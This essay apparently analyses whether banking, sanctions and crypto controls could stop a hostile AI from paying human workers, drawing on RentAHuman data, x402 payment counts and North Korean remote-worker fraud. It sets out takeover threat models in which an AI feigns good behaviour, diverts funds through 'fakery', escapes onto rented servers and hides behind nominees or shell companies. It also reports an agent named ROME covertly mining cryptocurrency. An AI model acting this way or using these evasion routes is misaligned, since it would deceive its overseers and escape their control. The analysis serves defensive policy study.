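# Could financial controls stop a hostile AI from paying human workers?

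## The argument and the steps a payment must pass through

Financial controls are the laws and powers that let governments, banks and payment firms decide who may hold or move money. Governments built most of them to hinder money laundering, terrorism and hostile states. They might also hinder a hostile AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims against human interests and outside human control, whether or not people know it yet. Such a system would be software, so to do anything in the physical world it would need machines it could operate or people willing to act for it. The usual way to get strangers to act is to pay them, so the argument is that blocking the payments would stop much of the work.

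### Why a hostile AI would need paid workers

Robots are still a poor substitute for people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated when AI systems could run the mines, power stations, chip factories and robot plants they depend on without human help. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, thought this more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has long written about robotics, gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty. Both expected an earlier stage in which an AI could direct people wearing cameras and earpieces to do whatever its robots can't. Cotra suggested that thousands of people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee guessed tens of millions of people, because the remaining jobs are so scattered. For example, a mine in Chile that supplies something essential would need workers on site.

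Those estimates are for sustaining a whole AI civilisation. A hostile AI that wanted a warehouse leased, a parcel collected and some servers plugged in might need only five people. The number of people it must pay depends heavily on what it is trying to do, so a control that would severely disrupt payments to millions of workers might not affect payments to a handful.

Pay is also only one way to get help. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky lists manipulation, deception, blackmail, threats, and sincere promises that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers well. Banks can't block threats, but pay works on strangers who don't believe in the cause, and someone who earns a normal fee for a normal errand has little reason to ask who wants it done. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reported that the website RentAHuman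 already lets AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hire people for physical errands.

Money buys some kinds of labour much better than others. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* gives the example of Blue Origin, a rocket company that started two years before SpaceX, had far more funding for most of its history, employs almost as many people, and still fell well behind. Its money did not buy the best engineers working at their best. A hostile AI could avoid much of this difficulty if it supplied the expertise itself and hired people only for physical work, as in the earpiece arrangement.

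### The argument for a cut-off and the argument against

The argument that financial controls could stop the pay has four premises:

1. A hostile AI needs human labour that it has to pay for.
2. The pay has to pass through institutions that people control.
3. Those institutions would refuse to handle it once they knew that the AI was hostile.
4. The channels that remained would be too small to pay the workers the AI needs.

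*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) was written to warn about cryptocurrency, but it also supports premise 2. Marino and Juels note that people generally have to hold and move ordinary money through banks and similar firms. That makes those firms a financial chokepoint, a place that many payments must pass through and where somebody can refuse or block them. They argue that the new kinds of harm they worry about do not arise when AI agents have access only to ordinary currency. If they are right, the cut-off argument is fairly strong for bank money but weak for crypto.

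The opposing argument denies that bank money is so safe:

1. A capable AI can earn money or steal it.
2. It can hold and spend the money through people, companies or crypto wallets that give no sign of an AI behind them.
3. Enough people will work for an employer they have never met, because they don't know what it is or don't mind.
4. The institutions therefore find out too late, or cannot tell which payments to refuse.

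Karnofsky's version requires an AI with only roughly human skills. He assumes that it takes 10^30 computing operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so the computers that trained the system could run several hundred million copies for a year. He thinks that if many of those copies had the skills of well-paid engineers and market traders, their combined economy could grow at least as big as the human one. To spend the money, an AI could sign a contract digitally and pay by bank transfer or in crypto, or leave the purchase to a human ally.

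The arithmetic is fine, but it tells us little about how much of that income a hostile AI could control. Copies running on a company's servers earn money for the company. To divert it, they would have to keep up what Cold Takes calls "fakery", making everything look like profitable work while moving funds to outside accounts. Karnofsky also considers a single AI that starts with almost no money, breaks into enough servers to copy itself a few times, finds a few human allies and starts trading. The money available in these two cases differs by many orders of magnitude, so premise 4 of the cut-off argument could easily hold for the single escaped AI and fail for the large workforce of copies.

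Stealing money is quicker than earning it. In Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, as summarised in SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an escaped AI named Sable gets the use of 2,000 AI processors through some combination of stolen cryptocurrency, bank fraud, blackmail and diverted computing capacity. If Anyone Builds It's *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the book's website, explains that the two writers were deliberately vague because they wanted to convey how many options such an AI would have. The story can't show how often any of these crimes would succeed, but it does show why closing one source of money might achieve little. In *AI Can Steal Crypto Now*, the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine joked that a superintelligent AI, asked how to make money, ought to answer that it would steal everyone's crypto (Levine, 2025).

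Karnofsky also describes how an AI could reward its allies without a payment, by giving them valuable intellectual property or instructions for making a great deal of money. Someone who receives a profitable trading strategy earns the money in the market, so the AI makes no transfer that a bank could block. This is a real gap in premise 2, though the method suits a few well-placed allies better than a crew of warehouse workers who expect regular wages.

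In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023) raised a different problem with premise 2, which is that people may not control the institutions for much longer. He described a world in which AI systems do most trades, run most investment firms and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. The bank's compliance department would then be largely AI as well. Christiano expects the many other systems to oppose a lone hostile AI or report it to humans. But the chokepoint fails if the monitoring systems turn hostile at the same time, which could happen if they all came out of training with the same flaw. He put the chance of outcomes of this kind at "tens of percent" rather than calling them very likely. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quoted another of Christiano's warnings, that an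 automated corporation "may just take the money and run", and replied that such fears do not fit what economists have learned about agents who fail the people they work for.

### Four steps from the AI to the worker

To pay a worker, the AI has to complete four steps: get money, hold it, move it, and leave the worker with something they can spend. Different bodies have control at each step, and who has control changes when the money is crypto.

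| Step | Who has control over ordinary money | Who has control over crypto |
|---|---|---|
| Getting it | Clients, online marketplaces and brokers; against theft, whoever guards the account | Exchanges that sell crypto; against theft, whoever guards the wallet or the code |
| Holding it | The bank or payment firm that keeps the account | A wallet company, if one holds the keys; the issuer, if the token is a stablecoin; otherwise only the user |
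| Moving it | The sending and receiving banks, and the card network for card payments | No single body for most coins; the issuer for a stablecoin |
| Making it spendable | The worker's bank, cash machine operators, shops' payment firms | Exchanges, crypto cash machines, and anyone who accepts crypto for goods |

The basic tool for ordinary money is the know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which legally requires a financial firm to establish who a customer is, both before opening an account and for as long as it stays open. If the customer is a company, the firm may also have to find the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, even if someone else's name is on the papers. An account freeze stops anyone from moving the money in an account. Freezing is simple once a bank knows which account to freeze, but knowing that usually depends on the identity checks having worked.

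A sanctions designation reaches further because once a government lists a person, group or crypto wallet address, everyone under its authority must refuse to deal with them, including firms that have never met the customer. Private card networks such as Visa and Mastercard can also stop a seller from taking their cards. They carry payment requests between the buyer's bank and the seller's bank under rules that both banks accept. None of these controls blocks payments made in cash or through informal brokers, such as those in the hawala system, who settle debts among themselves without a bank transfer.

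Crypto removes some of these controls but not others. Bitcoin and similar currencies run on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. A user with a self-custody wallet holds the secret keys personally, so no company can lock the wallet. Marino and Juels explain that no one can stop a transfer without controlling most of the computers in the network. A completed transfer is normally final. But the ledger is public. It shows addresses and amounts without names, and investigators can often link an address to a name when the money reaches a firm that checks identities.

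That usually happens at an off-ramp, any point where someone exchanges crypto for cash, bank money or goods. Regulators concentrate on off-ramps for this reason. Stablecoins, crypto tokens meant to hold the value of a currency (usually the dollar), pose a further risk for a hostile AI because the company that issues them can often block them at a chosen address. Marino and Juels doubt that these controls are enough. Some exchanges check identities badly or are in countries that don't require them to check, and stablecoins remain popular with money launderers even though issuers can often freeze them. Workers who can spend stablecoins directly may hardly need an exchange.

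Workers also have to trust that they will be paid, and few people want to work for an anonymous stranger who might not pay. Marino and Juels think smart contracts could solve this problem for a hostile AI. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds crypto and releases it automatically when certain conditions are met. It could keep paying workers even after the AI that wrote it had been shut down. But the program needs a way to verify that the work was done. This is easy for a stolen password and much harder for a repaired generator, where the contract would have to rely on an outside source of information that might be wrong or bribed.

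A cut-off needs to succeed at only one of the four steps, because every payment must pass through all of them. But the AI can pick a different route for each payment, so closing a step means closing every route through it.

### What the institutions know

Under Premise 3, the banks refuse once they know. How much they know could vary greatly, and it helps to distinguish three situations.

In the most difficult case, nobody knows that the AI is hostile. Karnofsky expects AIs with bad aims to mostly behave well while they wait for a good opportunity, and Christiano likewise thinks a takeover attempt would be a losing strategy for any model until it had a real chance of success. An AI in this position can use its owner's accounts, pay contractors on time and save money. KYC rules establish who a customer is and what the account is for, so an honest company with a secretly hostile AI in its finance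 department would pass those checks. Only the defences against ordinary crime still work, because a bank that notices a theft will investigate it whether or not it knows an AI is responsible.

In another case, people know the AI is hostile and institutions are willing to refuse it, but they cannot identify it because it hides behind others. It might act through nominees, people who lend their names to accounts or companies that someone else controls, or through shell companies, which are registered but do little or no real business. In Karnofsky's example, the whole operation might look like some people renting servers to run trading strategies. Marino and Juels add that an observer may be unable to tell an AI's blockchain transactions from a person's, and that suppliers may sell to it in good faith. Stopping the payments then depends on how well identity checks and tracing work.

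Finally, the AI might pay openly. Banks and workers would then know exactly what to refuse, and some workers would surely quit. Karnofsky imagines that by then AIs might have a headquarters dangerous enough that governments hesitate to attack it, or a deal with a government that has agreed to help. With such a deal, the AI could run its payroll through that country's banks.

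## How AI agents get money and pay people today

Some AI agents already pay people for physical work, usually with money from whoever runs them. A hostile AI could try to use the same services. The best documented is RentAHuman, a marketplace for errands. According to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder Patricia Tani launched it in early February 2026.

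### From a request to a paid worker

The agent starts by opening an account. RentAHuman provides a connector based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI agents use outside tools. According to the company's instructions, which Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp* reproduces, an agent can register itself with a name and an email address, without a human operator. It gets a cryptographic identity, which can show that two messages came from the same agent but not who runs it. One installation can hold several of these identities.

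The agent then needs a way to pay. On older freelance sites such as Upwork and Fiverr, the user has to give it card details or a login, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026). Payment companies now sell alternatives. Stripe's *Monetize your Model Context Protocol (MCP) server* explains how a business can charge agents in stablecoins or through tokens that stand in for a customer's card. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, offers crypto wallets whose keys belong to either the developer or the end user.

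On RentAHuman, an agent with a standard account receives a link to a Stripe checkout page, where someone has to pay before the job can go ahead. Enterprise customers pay after the work. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, a July 2026 profile of the interface, lists USDC as another way to pay. Customers can set a spending cap and an automatic top-up, each up to $100,000, according to API Evangelist's *Rentahuman Wallet API*. The interface has an operation that changes these settings, so a cap limits an agent only if the agent's key can't use that operation.

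To find a worker, the agent searches profiles by skill and price, or posts a bounty, which is a task with a fixed or hourly price that up to 500 people can take. A third party holds the money in escrow until the work is done. According to RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, the worker then sends proof, the customer approves it, and the money is released. If the customer does nothing, the worker still gets the money, two days after the deadline in the company's example. A dispute freezes the money until the company's staff have reviewed the case.

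The worker usually receives ordinary money. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), an Iranian lawyer reports finding card payments and bank transfers on the site's payment page. When he signed up from Iran, he learned from the site that bounties were not available there. He complains that automatic compliance filters block far more people than sanctions law requires. He is probably right, but his experience also shows that a marketplace can exclude everyone in a country before any of them takes a job.

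Stripe, RentAHuman, the bank that issued the card and the worker's bank could each refuse a RentAHuman payment. Opening a RentAHuman account is nearly anonymous, but paying by card is not, because a bank has checked the cardholder's identity. The main safeguard for card payments is therefore that bank's check on a human, perhaps done years earlier.

Other marketplaces have fewer of these safeguards. The connector directory Glama lists a service for hiring people in Russia that takes a 20% fee and handles all transactions in USDT, another dollar stablecoin. Glama's *mcp-humanpages* describes a marketplace where an agent can register itself and look up workers' wallet addresses, so it could pay them without a bank.

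### Few jobs for a great many workers

On February 20, 2026, about two weeks after the launch, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 open bounties that RentAHuman's public interface returned. Of these, 99 (33%) had been posted through MCP or another programming interface and the rest through the website. People can use programming interfaces too, but some of the accounts behaved much like software. One posted 20 bounties, typically 28 seconds apart. RentAHuman's data labelled the poster as human for 300 of the 303 bounties, including all 99 posted through a programming interface, so workers could not reliably tell whether they were working for a person or software.

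Two people then independently read every bounty to look for abuse. They agreed closely and sorted what they found into six classes: account fraud, impersonation, reconnaissance, social media manipulation, help getting past login codes, and referral fraud. One bounty offered $150 in crypto for each verified account at a financial company, and 35 people applied. Another offered $60 an hour to a native English speaker who would impersonate someone else in job interviews and daily team meetings. A third poster used software to hire people to phone organisations, including a public library, and fed the answers back into the software.

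The amount of abuse is less clear. The six classes add up to 35 bounties (12% of the sample), but the paper's later test of screening rules counts 51 (17%) as abusive. Some of the examples are also fairly innocent. One request that the coders marked as security-relevant was to bring a cold drink to a named man in Barcelona at an exact time. Krook's longer quotation of the same post shows that the agent was ordering a Pepsi for its own user, "my human David". The labels seem to cover potential as well as actual misuse.

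Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote seven simple screening rules, such as flagging requests to create accounts or to continue the conversation on another app. The rules caught all 51 cases with one false alarm, but they would probably do worse on new bounties, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after labelling the same bounties they tested them on. They concede that a careful poster could evade the rules by rewording a request, as a capable AI presumably would.

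There was little work on RentAHuman. The site claimed 539,000 registered workers, but the 303 bounties had room for only 12,049, or one place for every 45 people. One table in the paper puts the share of places filled at 0.8%, while the paper's count of 295 filled places implies 2.4%. By either figure, almost nobody was getting hired. Since 92% of the bounties allowed remote work, little of the work was physical labour that an AI can't do for itself.

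Reece Rogers, a reporter at WIRED, had the same experience, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He offered his labor at $5 an hour and heard from no one. He applied to tweet about a podcast for $10 and got no answer. An agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic, then sent ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. Finally he took a taxi to collect flyers that would earn him 50 cents each, but they weren't ready. He made nothing in two days, and every task he came across was advertising for AI startups.

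Some posters behaved as if they never intended to pay. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page for a bounty and sent a screenshot as proof, but the poster never accepted the application, so no payment fell due. Of 37 bounties that posters had marked as completed, 35 showed no worker hired. Financial controls can't stop AI agents from getting unpaid work this way, because there is no payment to block. I doubt this would help a hostile AI much, though, since people who will make a few clicks on a phone without being paid are unlikely to spend a day lifting servers on the same terms.

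RentAHuman has kept its workforce but isn't growing quickly. It had 776,000 sign-ups by July, according to JURIST, and its homepage listed more than 787,000 profiles in early December but doesn't show how many jobs have been completed. In Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, a startup investor's page about the company, Liteplo claims revenue of $20,000 a month within two weeks of launch, which is small for a site that had half a million users at the time. The same page lists live deployments, such as collecting data for robotics companies and a laundromat that an AI manages. Agents can also choose whom to hire. According to Futurism's *Liberation Day*, one picked someone from about 70 candidates to release a lobster, though its operators admitted to stepping in a few times.

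A hostile AI would have no shortage of applicants. Hundreds of thousands of people have offered to work for software, and many have seen so few paid jobs that a customer who reliably paid $25, the median price in the February sample, would be unusually attractive.

### Errands that add up to a crime

Krook's paper describes three scenarios in which the errands serve a criminal plan. In the first, a user asks for something legal and the agent commits a crime while carrying out the request. In the second, the user is anonymous and nobody can establish what they wanted. In the third, a user tells a team of agents to commit a crime, and the agents hire people who each do a small part.

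English law treats a person who helps or encourages a crime as if they had committed it, but only if they intended to help or encourage it. An AI is not a legal person and has no intent that a court could recognise. The workers may not know they are contributing to a crime. In Krook's first scenario the user didn't intend the crime either, so possibly no one is guilty. Krook proposes strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of intent, for users and workers who take risks that are common knowledge. He also proposes offences for people who deliberately get around an AI's safeguards, and would make developers liable for harm to the public at large.

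JURIST gives the example of an agent that stalks someone by splitting the work among several workers, so only the agent sees the whole pattern. The agent asks one worker to report what time the person leaves a building in the morning, another to photograph an address in the afternoon, and a third to note which car is parked outside a house at night.

Financial controls depend less on having a culprit, because a bank can close an account and a marketplace can refuse a customer without convicting anybody. But they need some reason for suspicion, and three $25 payments for three ordinary errands provide none. Krook's strict liability might help indirectly. A worker who could go to prison for a stranger's plan would have a reason to ask who the stranger was, and that might make labour more expensive for anyone who can't answer.

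### The size of agent payments

Outsiders can't see most card payments by agents, but one channel, x402, is public. It is an agent payment protocol, a technical standard that lets software pay for things automatically. A program requests data or a service, the server replies with a price, and the program sends back a signed permission to take the money. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the permission, submits the payment to a blockchain and pays the transaction fee.

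*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), published by the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, counted 198.9 million x402 payments since May 2025, worth about $52.7 million in total and about 26 cents each on average. Other counts differ a good deal. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured x402 on the blockchain Base over 280 days. It also made a rougher count on a second blockchain, Solana, and found 49.5 million payments worth $9.0 million. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives a lower, adjusted total, and OpenZeppelin (2026) cites a higher one from the crypto firm Keyrock.

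| Count | What it covers | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge | x402 on three blockchains since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Ling and colleagues | x402 on Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Visa | x402 since May 2025, adjusted | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Keyrock, via OpenZeppelin | Agent payments, May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |

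Averages obscure how unevenly value is distributed across x402 payments. Payments above $1 make up 95% of the total value, according to figures from the analysis company Chainalysis in crypto.news' *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*.

Most of this money didn't come from AI agents. Hodge first removed addresses that were paying themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. About 7.5% of that (roughly $1.9 million) passed a loose test for agent payments, which accepted any payer whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. About 0.6% (roughly $154,000) passed a stricter test, which also required the pattern to last for months and the payer either to appear in a public registry of agents or to have paid more than one seller. Hodge estimates the current volume from agents at about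 $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

These tests rely on a guess about how agents behave. Hodge notes that an agent built to buy one thing repeatedly would look like a simple script and fail both tests. But Ling and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They grouped wallets that shared a source of funds and checked whether the money ever left the group. On Base, the money demonstrably went in a circle in 21% of payments and stayed inside a linked group in another 64%. Such payments might come from companies faking demand or from one company's internal bookkeeping. At most $20.3 million of the $44.1 million could be independent trade, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service the researchers could name. Bitquery, a data company whose analysis was broader, found that nine tenths of the money did not involve an agent. Keyrock's figure of $73 million, which OpenZeppelin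 attributes to AI agents without qualification, is therefore almost certainly far too high.

These figures don't measure wages. Agents mostly use x402 to buy data and computing, and card payments on sites like RentAHuman aren't included. The figures do show that AI agents have spent very little through public blockchains so far. A $25 wage might stand out on x402, where it would be nearly a hundred times the average payment, but it would look normal on a card statement.

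The evidence supports the report that almost all x402 money is USDC. Hodge found that $52.47 million of $52.68 million (99.6%) was in USDC, using a test that would have counted any other token. Keyrock puts the share at 98.6%. Ling and colleagues can't test this because their method counts only USDC. A single company, Circle, could therefore block nearly all the money in this supposedly open system at any addresses it chose. Premise 2 of the cut-off argument, that pay has to pass through institutions, thus describes agents' current crypto payments quite well, because sellers ask for USDC and their customers have nothing to hide. A hostile AI might well choose a different token, and even if it used USDC, Circle would have to know which address to block.

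### Where an agent's money could come from

Nearly all the money that agents spend today belongs to their operators. This is also the easiest source of money for a hostile AI that nobody suspects, because it only has to make a few extra purchases within an approved budget. Spending caps limit the loss, and so does the simplest control, a person reading the statement. Some products also let the operator prevent the agent from paying at all. Sazabi's *RentAHuman* documents a connector for the company's agent, and the operator can restrict this connection to read-only access.

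Earning money is harder, at least when the customers are other agents. Ling and colleagues checked the main catalogue of services for sale through x402. Its 25,163 listings on Base directed payments to 811 separate recipients. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, and their median total income was $3.96. An AI that sold programming or design to human clients could presumably earn far more, but it would need an identity that clients and banks accept.

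An AI agent could also try to earn money by trading, which doesn't require clients. With a crypto wallet, it can buy and sell on a blockchain without anyone's approval, but it needs some money to start with and has to beat other traders, many of whom also use AI.

Some agents have tried to get resources without permission. Alibaba researchers training a coding agent named ROME reported that the company's cloud firewall had flagged suspicious traffic from their servers, which they traced to the agent. It had opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and diverted processors from training to mining cryptocurrency, although its instructions called for neither. Financial controls played no part in detecting it. Mining pays new coins to whatever wallet address the miner enters, so no bank or client could refuse the payment.

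In December 2025, researchers at Anthropic and the MATS training programme tested how much AI agents could steal from smart contracts, using simulated copies of real blockchains. The agents built working attacks that would have taken $4.6 million from contracts that thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. On 2,849 newer contracts with no known flaws, the agents found two new flaws worth $3,694, and the search cost $3,476 in computing with the cheaper of the two models. A profit of about $200 would not fund a payroll, but models have improved greatly in the year since, and stealing doesn't require customers, an employer or an identity check.

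### Whether a wallet makes an AI independent

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Ari Juels co-edited, argues that a crypto wallet automates an AI agent's payments but does not make the agent more autonomous. Crypto companies often claim that a wallet lets an agent earn, spend and survive on its own, which the survey calls a misconception. With a wallet, the agent can pay without waiting for a person to approve, but an ordinary bank or card company can offer the same thing. The survey distinguishes intelligence autonomy, the ability to act on what one perceives and learns, from execution autonomy, which is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. Modern agents already have a lot of intelligence autonomy. A wallet adds to neither kind, and whoever runs the servers can still switch the agent off.

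That is correct for an agent on its operator's servers, but an operator has no reason to switch off a secretly hostile AI that does its job well.

The argument is weaker when the AI rents its own servers, because a wallet then helps it survive by paying the rent. The hosting company, rather than the operator, now has the power to switch the AI off, but it may not know that its customer is an AI. In one respect, renting makes financial controls more effective, because an AI that can't pay its host loses its computing as well as its workers.

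An AI might also run on many rented machines, or on hardware of its own. Allen and colleagues discuss networks in which people rent out their processors to strangers, and think that running a model there is likely to be cheaper than in an ordinary data centre, at least for small jobs. They also describe secure hardware that can hide a program from other people, including its users. They don't combine the two when they discuss wallets, but an AI that combined them might have hundreds of hosts, none of whom knew what they were hosting. Training a large new model this way would be much harder, because the connections between the machines are slow. An AI with its own hardware wouldn't need hosts, but somebody would still have to rent the building, pay for electricity and replace failed parts, and police could seize the machines if they found them.

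The survey's summary lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with crypto, and calls for research into which of these dangers are realistic. A wallet alone doesn't make an AI independent, but a wallet together with servers that no opponent controls might make it nearly independent.

Workers can be paid after the AI that hired them is shut down, even without a smart contract. RentAHuman automatically releases escrowed money to the worker if nobody disputes it, so someone hired the day before a shutdown could still finish the job and collect the fee.

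## Identity checks, borrowed identities and shell companies

A hostile AI that nobody suspects can spend money through its owner's accounts. One that has escaped, or wants to hide its spending from its owner, needs another account. Banks and the stricter crypto exchanges check their customers' identities, and they designed those checks for people and for companies that people own.

### What a bank checks

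A new customer usually has to show a passport or other government photo ID. Many firms that open accounts online also ask for a short video of the customer's face. Software compares the face with the ID and looks for signs that a live person is in front of the camera. A company has to show its registration papers and name its beneficial owners. The bank also asks what the account is for and, if something seems risky, where the money came from.

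Most countries base their rules on the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body that works against money laundering. Their main principle is that banks should check riskier customers more closely. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) gives the example of someone who arrives at a branch with a suitcase of cash. This is legal, but the bank should ask for more proof of identity and evidence of where the money came from, and report the visit to the authorities.

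Checks continue after the account opens. Older monitoring systems follow fixed rules, such as flagging any transfer above a certain size or any name on a sanctions list. Newer ones learn what crime looks like from past transactions. *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes an experiment by the Bank for International Settlements in which AI models improved the detection of previously unseen criminal behaviour by 26%.

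Only some of these checks rely on the customer having a body. Branch visits and live face checks do so directly, and passports do so indirectly, because a government issued the passport to a person with that face. The question about beneficial owners relies on the chain of ownership ending with a human being. Questions about money don't require a body, and a hostile AI's account might look exactly like that of a small business that receives fees from clients and pays five people every month.

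Even the face check is weaker than it seems, because an online check examines a video of a body and not the body itself.

### Forged identities

Arnold used to investigate North Korea's finances for the United Nations. His paper draws on official reports, earlier research and interviews with AI experts. It mixes documented cases with predictions that are much more alarming.

In most documented cases, people used AI to help with frauds they already knew how to commit. North Koreans applying for remote jobs have used it to write CVs, invent online personas and change their faces during live video interviews. The FBI warned employers about this face-swapping in January 2025, according to RUSI's *Beware the Robots*, an earlier commentary by Arnold. US financial firms reported more suspected deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, video or audio of people) in 2023 and 2024, often in attempts to get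 a false identity document past a bank. In Southeast Asia, criminals used malware to steal bank customers' facial data. In Hong Kong, an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals nearly $27 million after a video call with AI-generated versions of the company's senior officers.

These cases show that forgers can sometimes fool a camera, but not how often they get through a bank's checks. Part of the rise in reports comes from forgeries that banks caught. Forgery also worked before AI. One North Korean, Kim Chol Sok, used fake passports and identity papers to run several hotels, restaurants and casinos in Cambodia.

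Arnold predicts that AI will set up and manage large networks of shell companies, each with its own paperwork and a basic website, and keep them dormant until needed. He also expects networks of AI agents to keep moving money after police arrest the people who started them. According to the paper's summary, countries seeking weapons of mass destruction are already beginning to use AI to probe banks' screening systems for weaknesses. But the relevant chapter only describes what such a system could do and gives no example of a country using one. FATF concluded in 2025 that the evidence on AI and sanctions evasion was "too nascent to draw conclusions", which Arnold criticised as a lack of forward thinking.

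The prediction about shell companies is the most convincing, because using AI would remove a known weakness of these networks. Arnold points out that investigators often uncover them through clerical mistakes or shared addresses. UN investigators, for example, found several registration errors for a single ship, the MT Koti, which led them to networks they hadn't known about. Current AI agents could easily fill in hundreds of forms without repeating an address. They would have more trouble hiding that all the companies got their money from the same place.

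Banks can also make forgery harder by reading the chip in modern passports, which contains a digital signature from the government that issued the passport. An AI that can draw a perfect passport can't produce that signature, so the chip is much better evidence than a photograph of the passport. To pass this check, a hostile AI would probably need a real passport and a real person to go with it.

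### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea has shown on a large scale how people can work and get paid under other people's names. Arnold explains that the country used to earn money by sending labourers abroad. In 2017 the UN Security Council banned this and told member states to send the workers home by December 2019. The pandemic then closed North Korea's borders, and the government turned to remote work. It deployed thousands of IT workers, mostly in China, Russia and Southeast Asia, who took jobs with foreign companies under false identities. A worker could bring in up to $300,000 a year, according to US guidance from 2022.

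The total was nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the US Treasury's March 2026 press release *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* (DPRK means North Korea). The North Korean government reportedly keeps most of the wages.

The scheme requires helpers in the United States as well as stolen identities, because an American employer typically sends a new employee a laptop at a US address and expects the person to log in from there. The North Koreans pay these helpers to receive the laptops, keep them running and connect them so that someone overseas can control them. The US Treasury's *2026 National Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment* (2026) describes several of the resulting prosecutions.

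Christina Chapman ran one of these "laptop farms" from her home in Arizona between October 2020 and October 2023. She looked after more than 90 laptops and sent another 49 devices to Dandong, a Chinese city on the North Korean border. The workers she helped got jobs at more than 300 US companies, and the scheme made over $17 million for her and North Korea. She pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a court sentenced her to 102 months in prison. She also had to pay $176,850 and give up $284,666 meant for the North Koreans.

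In June 2025 prosecutors charged a New Jersey resident, six Chinese nationals and two Taiwanese nationals over a similar scheme, and a second American agreed to plead guilty. According to the indictment, the group used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at over 100 companies and brought in more than $5 million between 2021 and October 2024. Two members set up shell companies with websites and bank accounts so that the workers would appear to belong to real American businesses. Employers paid into these accounts, and much of the money then went overseas.

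The helpers in the New Jersey case received at least $696,000, or about 14% of the revenue. Freelancers who rent out their accounts to North Koreans reportedly keep 20% of the earnings. These shares are a rough price for the use of a human identity. A hostile AI that had to give up a fifth of its money could still pay most of the workers it could otherwise have paid.

The authorities recovered little of the money in the New Jersey case. The 29 accounts they seized held only tens of thousands of dollars, at most about 2% of what the scheme had earned. They also found more than 70 laptops and remote-control devices when they searched eight places in three states. Seizing a laptop ends a job and its future income, but it doesn't recover wages that have already left the country.

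Washington has also used sanctions. On March 12, 2026, it imposed them on six people and two companies that it accused of helping the scheme from North Korea, Vietnam, Laos and Spain. It had already imposed three rounds in July and August 2025, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). One of the six, Nguyen Quang Viet, ran a Vietnamese company and had converted about $2.5 million into crypto for North Koreans over two years. Another, Yun Song Guk, led a group of freelance IT workers in Laos and had arranged several dozen payments with a third man on the list, worth just over $70,000 in total. The $2.5 million is about 0.3% of what the whole scheme earned in 2024, though these people may have moved other money that investigators didn't find.

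A fourth man on the list, Do Phi Khanh, acted for Kim Se Un, a North Korean who was already under US sanctions. The US Treasury thinks Do probably let Kim open bank accounts in his name. A bank checking its customers against the sanctions list would have missed any such account, because the customer was Do, who was not yet on the list. Do has now been added, but Kim can look for someone else whose name he can use.

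A hostile AI could copy much of this scheme, and in some ways more cheaply. It could do the remote job itself, so it wouldn't need thousands of trained programmers or housing for them in China. It could also work for many employers at once. But at first it would lack officials like North Korea's, who can meet people in person and make long-term deals with them. For example, the Russian businessman Gayk Asatryan signed a ten-year contract to bring 30 North Korean IT workers to his company. A North Korean consular official in Russia worked with another Russian to turn crypto worth nearly $600,000 into dollars in cash. An AI without a friendly government would have to find all its helpers online.

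### Buying a company without showing a passport

A company can hold a bank account, sign contracts and employ people, and an outsider can't tell from its name who controls it. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how easily a stranger could buy a company anonymously. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent more than 7,000 emails to 3,773 corporate service providers, the firms that set up and sell companies, in 182 countries. They asked what a company would cost and what identity documents they would have to provide. International rules require that the authorities can find a company's real owner, which in practice depends on the provider having asked for proof of identity.

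Of the providers that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all. When discussing confidentiality in an earlier exchange, one firm said it collected no information and so had none to disclose.

The researchers also varied the emails at random to learn what made providers more careful. Some consultants came from countries with a lot of corruption and said they worked in government procurement. Others had possible links to terrorism. Both kinds got fewer replies, but the providers that did reply were less likely to ask for certified documents. Reminding providers of the rules made no difference, even when the email mentioned penalties. When the email offered extra money to skip the paperwork, far fewer providers asked for certified identification.

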